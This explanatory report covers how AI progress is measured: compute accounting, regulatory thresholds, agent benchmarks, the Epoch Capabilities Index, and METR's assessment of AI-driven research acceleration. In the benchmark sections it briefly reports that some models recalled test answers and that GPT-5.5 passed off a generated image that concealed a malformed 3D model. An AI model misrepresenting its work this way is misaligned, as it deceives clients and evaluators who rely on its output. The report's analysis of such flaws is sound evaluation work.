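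*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed, or would serve many students, distillation was more efficient up to a compute limit that rose with the size of the student. When a developer had to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training used compute better. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training reached a loss at least as low as distillation did. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could not imitate it well.

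Even an analyst who ignores the teacher's training should count the compute used to run it. Training a student with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, and a forward pass through a teacher with $M$ parameters takes about $2M$. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, its forward pass takes about $20N$ operations per token, so the whole process uses more than four times as much compute as the student's training alone.

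Synthetic data raises the same question. If one model of DeepSeek-V3's size generated training text for another of the same size, counting the first model's pre-training compute toward the second would roughly double the second's total. The first model may also have been trained on text from an older model, so a full count would have to include every earlier model in the chain, usually from companies that publish very little.

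### Data as a separate entry

Better data probably explains a good deal of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI discusses Millidge's argument that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. The training data supplier Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

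Spending on this scale makes it likely that data matters, but does not measure how much. Patel and Han's experiments are stronger evidence, since newer data saved more compute than newer recipes did. However, some estimates that leave out distilled models where possible still find very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that better data can account for the whole difference.

An analyst who accepts the argument still has to decide how to classify gains from better data. When a large model writes or filters the text, part of the gain comes from earlier computation, which depends on having enough chips. When experts write worked solutions, the gain comes mostly from human labour. When a developer finds a better rule for removing duplicates, the gain is close to an ordinary algorithmic improvement. A chip shortage would affect these gains differently, so counting them all as "software" would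 make software progress look less dependent on hardware than it is.

### Cheaper tasks and new tasks

Software can reduce the compute needed for a task that models already perform, or it can let them perform a task for the first time. Most measures of algorithmic progress capture the first kind of gain, since they track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Distillation mainly produces gains of this kind.

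Tadepalli keeps the two apart in a model of automated AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can perform, and efficiency is how much they produce per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks left to humans hold back the rest. If AI performs a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, then even unlimited computing can raise research output above what humans achieve alone by at most a factor of

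$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when half of the tasks are automated and about 370 when 90% are. A thousandfold efficiency gain cannot raise output past the limit of 6, but new capabilities can raise the limit itself. Capability gains alone run into trouble too, because they spread a fixed number of chips over more tasks.

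Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 3.45 doublings of the limit set by capability, but only 1.07 doublings of efficiency. A single figure for software would hide which of the two is holding research back. For research automation, the distinction between capability and efficiency may therefore matter more than the one between hardware and software.

### An account for each purpose

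Someone forecasting chips should count only physical compute, in a fixed number format, and list the gains from narrower formats separately, because those gains also depend on software.

Effective compute is useful for capability forecasts as long as the forecaster states the reference method and the scale. Compute savings from distillation belong only in forecasts of when followers will catch up, which should also count the compute used to run the teacher model. A forecast for a leading laboratory should include the compute used to make synthetic data. In both cases, the forecaster has to estimate separately which new tasks the models will be able to do.

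Legislators tend to regulate physical training compute because it is easier to define and verify than effective compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. But a fixed threshold weakens as algorithms improve. At the rates that *The Closing Window* cites, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by between 3 and 60 every year to keep it at the same level of capability. If the threshold stayed fixed, a capability that now requires ten times that much compute would fall below it in 2.1 years at the slow rate and in seven months at the fast one.

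Monitoring chips becomes harder as algorithms improve. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, about 900 H100s could perform $10^{25}$ operations in a year. If the compute needed for the same ability fell tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, about nine H100s would be enough two years later. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes that governments restrict some research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. It also warns that a training threshold misses abilities that a model gains by running for longer.

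Distillation opens a more immediate gap in compute thresholds. If DistilBERT's ratio of student to teacher training compute held for a teacher trained with $10^{26}$ FLOPs, a student with 97% of the teacher's performance would need $3\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, which is below a threshold of $10^{25}$ that counts the final run alone. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Inspectors would then need the teacher's training records, which the student's developer may not have if another company trained the teacher.

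## What a capability score for a software agent must specify

Lawmakers who regulate training compute care mainly about what a model can do. Developers publish many scores that appear to measure this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the model the company released in November 2026, lists 49.1% on a programming test and 41.3% on a test of freelance work. To interpret either percentage, a reader must know which tasks the agent attempted, what counted as success, how much time and money it could spend, which scaffold it ran in, what the testers compared it with, and what unit the number is in.

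### Tasks, rules, budgets and scaffolds

The choice of tasks alone can change a score severalfold. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published a programming benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. None of these scores is the share of programming work that the model can do, because the tasks are not a random sample of that work.

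The ranking of models can also change. Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index of software engineering tests, but GPT-6 Astra leads 42.8% to 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026).

The rule for success has to cover cases such as refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions in its place, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards, and as Mythos, which is for approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a score has to state which one the testers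 used.

Budgets matter because an agent can often do better work with more compute. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting first of 74 models. At that setting, each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes, and the model ranked last of 73 on cost.

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of freelance projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop by clicking and typing. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page of results on a benchmark of bug fixes, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in a score across that date need not mean that the model improved. The SWE-bench team runs every model in the same small agent for one of its leaderboards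 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). This removes differences in scaffold, though a developer could reasonably object that its model does better in the scaffold its customers use.

Testers can compare an agent with human professionals, other models or a fixed standard such as a set of software tests. An agent can beat every other model and still fall short of a professional. The score's unit might be the share of tasks passed, rating points, dollars or the working time a human would need.

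### What each kind of scale permits

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

| Scale | Changes that preserve the meaning | Example | A claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Places in a race | "B is better than A" |
| Interval | $x \to ax+b$, with $a>0$ | Degrees Celsius | "B gained twice as much as A" |
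| Ratio | $x \to ax$, with $a>0$ | Seconds, dollars | "B is twice as fast as A" |

Calling one agent "twice as capable" as another would require a ratio scale of capability, meaning a scale with a real zero. Time has a real zero, so an agent can be "twice as fast" as another. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

The ratio between two agents' pass rates applies only to the tasks they were tested on. A pass rate has a true zero, so an agent that passes 40 tasks out of 100 passes twice as many as one that passes 20, but the ratio may differ on other tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.2 times as much as Kimi K3 on version 1.1 (54.6% against 44.2%) and 2.6 times as much on version 2.0 (45.5% against 17.7%), though neither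 model had changed. The ranking was also only partly stable, with SWE-2 third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

Differences between pass rates are also easy to misread. Increases from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both gains of five percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of the failures and the second removes half.

### Definitions that cover every task

A definition of intelligence that took in every possible task would not depend on anyone's selection. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

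$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule for choosing each action from everything observed so far. An environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward after each action, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The set $E$ contains every such environment that a computer program could simulate. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

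Nobody can compute this number, partly because the sum has infinitely many terms, but mainly because of $K$. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those may run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective. The weights are also odd for practical purposes. A specific code repository with a specific bug takes many thousands of bits to describe, so fixing the bug would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter also set no limit on how much compute the agent may use to choose an action.

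Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure in 2011 by sampling programs in one language and limiting how long each could run. Those choices set a population of tasks and a budget, which the formula had seemed not to require.

François Chollet took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so Chollet argued that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. Without the averaging over tasks and possible courses of training, the definition comes down to

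$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's training covered. Priors are the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet defined all three through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. The practical version was a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver sees a few examples of an unfamiliar rule for changing coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little prior knowledge, but the score is a pass rate that isn't adjusted for what a model trained on trillions of tokens already knew.

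Chollet's definition of intelligence is useful to someone who wants to know how a model will handle something new, but an employer mostly wants bugs fixed. If two agents fix the same bugs at the same price and one needed a thousand times more training, that one is less intelligent by Chollet's definition. The employer has little reason to care about the difference unless the training included the answers to the test that persuaded the employer to use the agent.

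### Passing the tests and getting merged

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. Its change passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that already succeeded. The projects are unevenly represented. In the full SWE-bench, the web framework Django supplied 850 of 2,294 tasks, according to Willison's breakdown.

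By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company would stop reporting the benchmark. Software engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

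About 82 of the benchmark's tasks (16%) are flawed. If an agent could pass none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, barely above what the best models had already scored.

Some models had prior information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one, it named both a parameter that the bug report did not require and the Django release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number.

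OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. One likely reason is that some tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete change can pass. Flawed tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

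Even sound tests would leave out much of what a project needs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, studied changes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It found that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would not merge roughly half of them. At that rate, an agent that scored 60% would have about 30% of its changes merged. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would.

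Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours per task, and listed the faults that would make them reject a change. One task is to replace every warning message in a program with a call to a new warning function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old output command for the remaining lines. The program still prints the same text, but the maintainer would reject the change because if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

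A change with any blocking fault scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points for quality. Fable 5.2's 49.1% on version 2.0 is therefore an average score, and does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes. At least 49.1% of its changes must be free of blocking faults, because no change can earn more than full marks.

Automatic tests and a language model, rather than a maintainer, check each change against the maintainers' criteria, so the score is a prediction of what the maintainers would decide. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort level and reported the result from the best level, which slightly favours models with more levels. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, which helps keep the answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from auditing the benchmark as OpenAI audited the SWE-bench benchmarks.

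### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that freelancers had already done, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each of its 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are 28.9 hours and $633 because a few projects were very large.

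Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By November 2026 Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 was 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project. If we treat the projects as a random sample, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six points either way, so its lead is real, but the order of the other two is not established.

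Some of the sixteenfold rise came from better scaffolds and larger budgets. For an update between those two dates, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which reached 15.8%. Anthropic's page gives the effort setting used for the 41.3% score and refers readers to the model's system card for the rest of the method. Sampling error can't explain an increase this large, but nobody has separated the model's contribution from that of its setup.

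The 41.3% figure also applies only to the kinds of work tested, not to remote work as a whole. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or being part of a team, as well as back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily judge on a web page.

Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four older models. On two newer models it was far too generous:

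| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so its results can be used to rank models but not to calculate ratios between them. Human evaluators found that Opus 4.8 completed a third more projects than GPT-5.5, while the judge's results showed a 5% difference. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image of a bathroom that came from an image generator and did not show its actual 3D model, which was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this.

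### Head-to-head ratings

When most agents fail most projects, a pass rate can't show which of them came closer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the work of two agents at a time, and turned the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess. The expected result depends only on the difference between the ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

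A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and an agent rated 1,000 is not twice as good as one rated 500.

A gap also shows how often one agent wins, not by how much. If evaluators slightly preferred one agent's work every time, the gap would grow without limit, even though a client might hardly notice the difference. Both agents may also do poor work. Manus was 98 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predicts that it would win about 64% of comparisons, but each agent failed more than 97% of the projects.

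The rating also depends on all the opponents, because each agent's single number has to fit every pairing at once and may fit a particular pairing poorly. Mazeika and colleagues set the human professionals at 1,000, and Manus was rated 509. The formula converts that gap into an expected score of 5.6% for Manus against the professionals, more than twice the 2.5% it achieved.

The 2025 agents ranked differently when measured in a different unit. The last column adds up what the professionals had charged for the projects each agent completed.

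| Agent | Automation rate | Elo | Value of completed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

ChatGPT agent ranks fifth by automation rate and third by Elo. Chance explains some of this difference, since most neighbours in the automation-rate ranking are only one project apart, but rankings can also differ because the two units measure different things. In Anthropic's table for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a checklist, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1,800 to 1,785 in Elo. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons.

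### Cost per success

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A passes 60 and costs $12 per attempt, while agent B passes 40 and costs $2 per attempt. The cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successes, or $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost per attempt and $p$ is the pass rate.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 40% |
| Cost per attempt | $12 | $2 |
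| Cost per success | $20 | $5 |
| Cost per success, with $30 of checking per attempt | $70 | $80 |

A has the higher pass rate, but B costs a quarter as much per success before counting the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. If a person spends $30 of working time checking each attempt, A costs less per success. The two break even when checking costs $18 per attempt.

Cost per success also leaves out the tasks an agent fails to complete. B fails on 60 tasks, and running it again may not help if it fails for the same reason each time. If a person finishes every failed task for $100, the average cost per task, excluding the cost of checking, is $12 + 0.4 × $100 = $52 with A and $2 + 0.6 × $100 = $62 with B. Which agent is better depends on the buyer's other costs, so a single score combining price and success would suit only some buyers.

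The budgets for the Remote Labor Index show that such a reversal is possible with real agents. If every project had used its full budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950 with Claude Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many. Most projects finished below the cap, so both figures are upper limits, and actual spending might rank the agents differently.

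Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings called autoflation. For each project, they take the price of the professional or of the cheapest agent that succeeded, whichever is lower, and then calculate the percentage by which the total price of the projects has fallen. The real saving would be smaller, because the formula leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on checking, as if the client knew in advance which agent would succeed.

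### Whether capability has a natural axis

Some critics doubt that general capability can have a scale. The numbers on a ruler have meaning because two one-metre rods laid end to end measure two metres, but no comparable operation combines two agents into one that is twice as capable. A chart of capability over time therefore has no natural vertical axis, and the shape of its curve depends on the axis its maker chose.

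The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% and then to 41.3%. In percentage points, the second step was almost twice as big as the first, at 25.5 against 13.3. But the odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rose by a factor of 7.3 in the first step and only 3.7 in the second. Whether the steps are getting bigger or smaller therefore depends on which scale is used.

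An index that combines tests of different skills needs a rule for weighting them, which is another arbitrary choice. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (53.9% to 51.4%), but lower on FrontierCode 2.0 (41.1% to 49.1%). Which model is more capable overall depends on how much weight each test gets.

The usual reply is that a metric need only predict something people care about. A lender can use a credit score without believing that creditworthiness has a natural unit, as long as borrowers with higher scores repay more often. By the same reasoning, the better axis for a capability chart is the one that makes later results easier to predict from past ones, or that tracks an outcome such as the cost of finished work. Forecasters can test which axis is better by making predictions and comparing them with what happens.

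The reply is convincing for any stated purpose, but it doesn't justify the phrase "twice as capable", because a scale that predicts freelance earnings may predict nothing about scientific research. It also means that anyone who offers a metric must check it against outcomes that weren't used to build it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of its capability index, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

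## One scale built from many tests

Most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In March 2023 GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1% of a harder set modelled on an American mathematics competition. GSM8K had saturated, meaning that the best systems all scored too high on it to be told apart. By August 2025 the competition set was nearly saturated too. GPT-5 solved 87% of it, and 25% of FrontierMath, which is harder still. None of these tests can track progress over the whole period, so Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number.

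### Item response theory

The method comes from educational testing. When students sit different exams, an examiner can't compare their marks directly, because one exam may be harder. Item response theory solves this by estimating each student's ability and the difficulty of each question (or "item") together. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. Nobody has to rate the questions in advance, because a question that even able students get wrong must be hard.

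Epoch AI treats each model as a student and each benchmark as a question that can earn part marks:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as the ARC-AGI puzzles, but its slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. So a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

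If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the exponent for a model at 160 is $-0.2\times10=-2$, and the expected score is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The last column shows a second benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 170.

| Capability | Expected score, difficulty 150 | Expected score, difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |
| 166 | 96% | 31% |
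| 176 | 99% | 77% |

An increase from 166 to 176 on the index corresponds to a gain of about three percentage points on the easier benchmark, which a few badly written tasks could hide, and 46 points on the harder one. The index can therefore keep rising after a benchmark saturates, as long as people keep making harder ones.

The formula assumes that scores can run from 0 to 100%, but on some real tests they can't. If a sixth of the tasks on the easier benchmark were broken, a perfect model would score about 83%, and the formula would put its capability at 158. Only the model's results on other tests could correct that estimate.

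### Comparing models that took different tests

Two models can be compared without a shared test if other models link the tests they took. Suppose model A scored 80% on an easy test and model B scored 50% on a hard one. A third model took both, scoring 95% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 0.1. Solving the formula for capability gives

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

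where $p$ is the score. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Model A is $\ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1$, or 13.9 points, above the difficulty of the easy test.
2. The third model is 29.4 points above the easy test and 13.9 below the hard one, so the hard test is 43.3 points more difficult.
3. Model B scored 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of the hard test.
4. Model B is therefore 43.3 − 13.9 = 29.4 points above model A.

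A single link is sensitive to small changes in score. If the third model had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the gap between A and B would be 34.8 points. Near the top and bottom of a test, small differences in score translate into large differences in capability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

With many links, the errors partly cancel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. It estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best fit all the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced this single best fit with a range of plausible values for every quantity, so each model now has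 an uncertainty interval as well as a score.

The fit uses only test scores, not release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

### Choosing the zero and the unit

The formula depends only on $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how big a point is, so someone has to choose both.

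Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios between scores have no meaning, as with degrees Celsius, so a model at 160 is not 7% more capable than one at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points. GPT-4's 1.60 converts to 125, close to its present score of 126. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points, and the researchers extrapolated that rate to forecast capabilities up to October 2028.

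A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. Kimi K2 scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's 2025 data and 140.6 by September 2026, after new data and the change of method. The difference is equivalent to about five months of progress at the frontier.

### The trend at the frontier

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index has since risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by 6 points a year.

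The line has predicted well so far. Epoch AI fitted it to scores as of 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5, released in June, led with 162.5 points (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). Extended to late September, the line gives 166 (90% prediction interval 163 to 172). GPT-6 Astra, the leader that month, scored 166.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether the faster pace was real. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which was apparently due to reasoning models.

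But the non-reasoning models improved unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5 then reached 137.6 in February 2025, so nearly the whole rise came in the last twelve months, at about 11 points a year. GPT-4's interval is wide, from 121 to 130, so error in its score may partly explain the flat first year. Either way, the contrast between 6 and 14 points a year probably exaggerates what reasoning added.

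### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An index of this kind was the main public evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI systems were already speeding up the development of their successors. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI.

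Anthropic measured progress on AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's index. To build it, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few benchmarks appear in both the internal and public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

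Public scores also suggest an acceleration, though less firmly. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the second period instead ends in September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points, the rate is only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up, since its best model was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and led the index by the following June.

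Unreleased models help explain METR's higher figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's own figures once gave that argument some support, because Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line but the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above it.

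The cause is less certain than the acceleration. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that software can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

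The number matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment that the company had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

Cotra also worked out what a doubling would imply for research. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if software alone caused the doubling, software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its earlier rate. Finding better software takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about what caused the doubling, Cotra estimated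 that researchers' work sped up 4- to 9-fold. With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives only about a threefold speed-up, assuming software had supplied half to two thirds of earlier growth.

### What "twice as fast" assumes

The policy threshold and Cotra's calculation both rely on a ratio between two rates of progress. Changing the zero or the unit of the index doesn't affect the ratio, but stretching one part of the scale does. Suppose a company's best model scores 140, then 147 a year later and 161 a year after that. The table shows these three models on four scales that rank them in the same order.

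| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 140 | 147 | 161 | 2.0 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 5 points | 1 hour | 2.6 hours | 18.4 hours | 9.6 |
| Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and slope 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 98.5% | 0.6 |
| Index on which a point counts half as much for every ten points higher | 0 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 1.0 |

Depending on the scale, progress doubled, rose almost tenfold, slowed or stayed the same. The second row is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index.

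Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a ten-point increase is equally impressive anywhere on it. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, ten more points always multiply the odds of success by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This constant ratio follows from the choice of a logistic curve. Someone could stretch part of the scale and change the curve to compensate, and the new version would predict every score equally well, so test scores alone can't show that the intervals are equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection about IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

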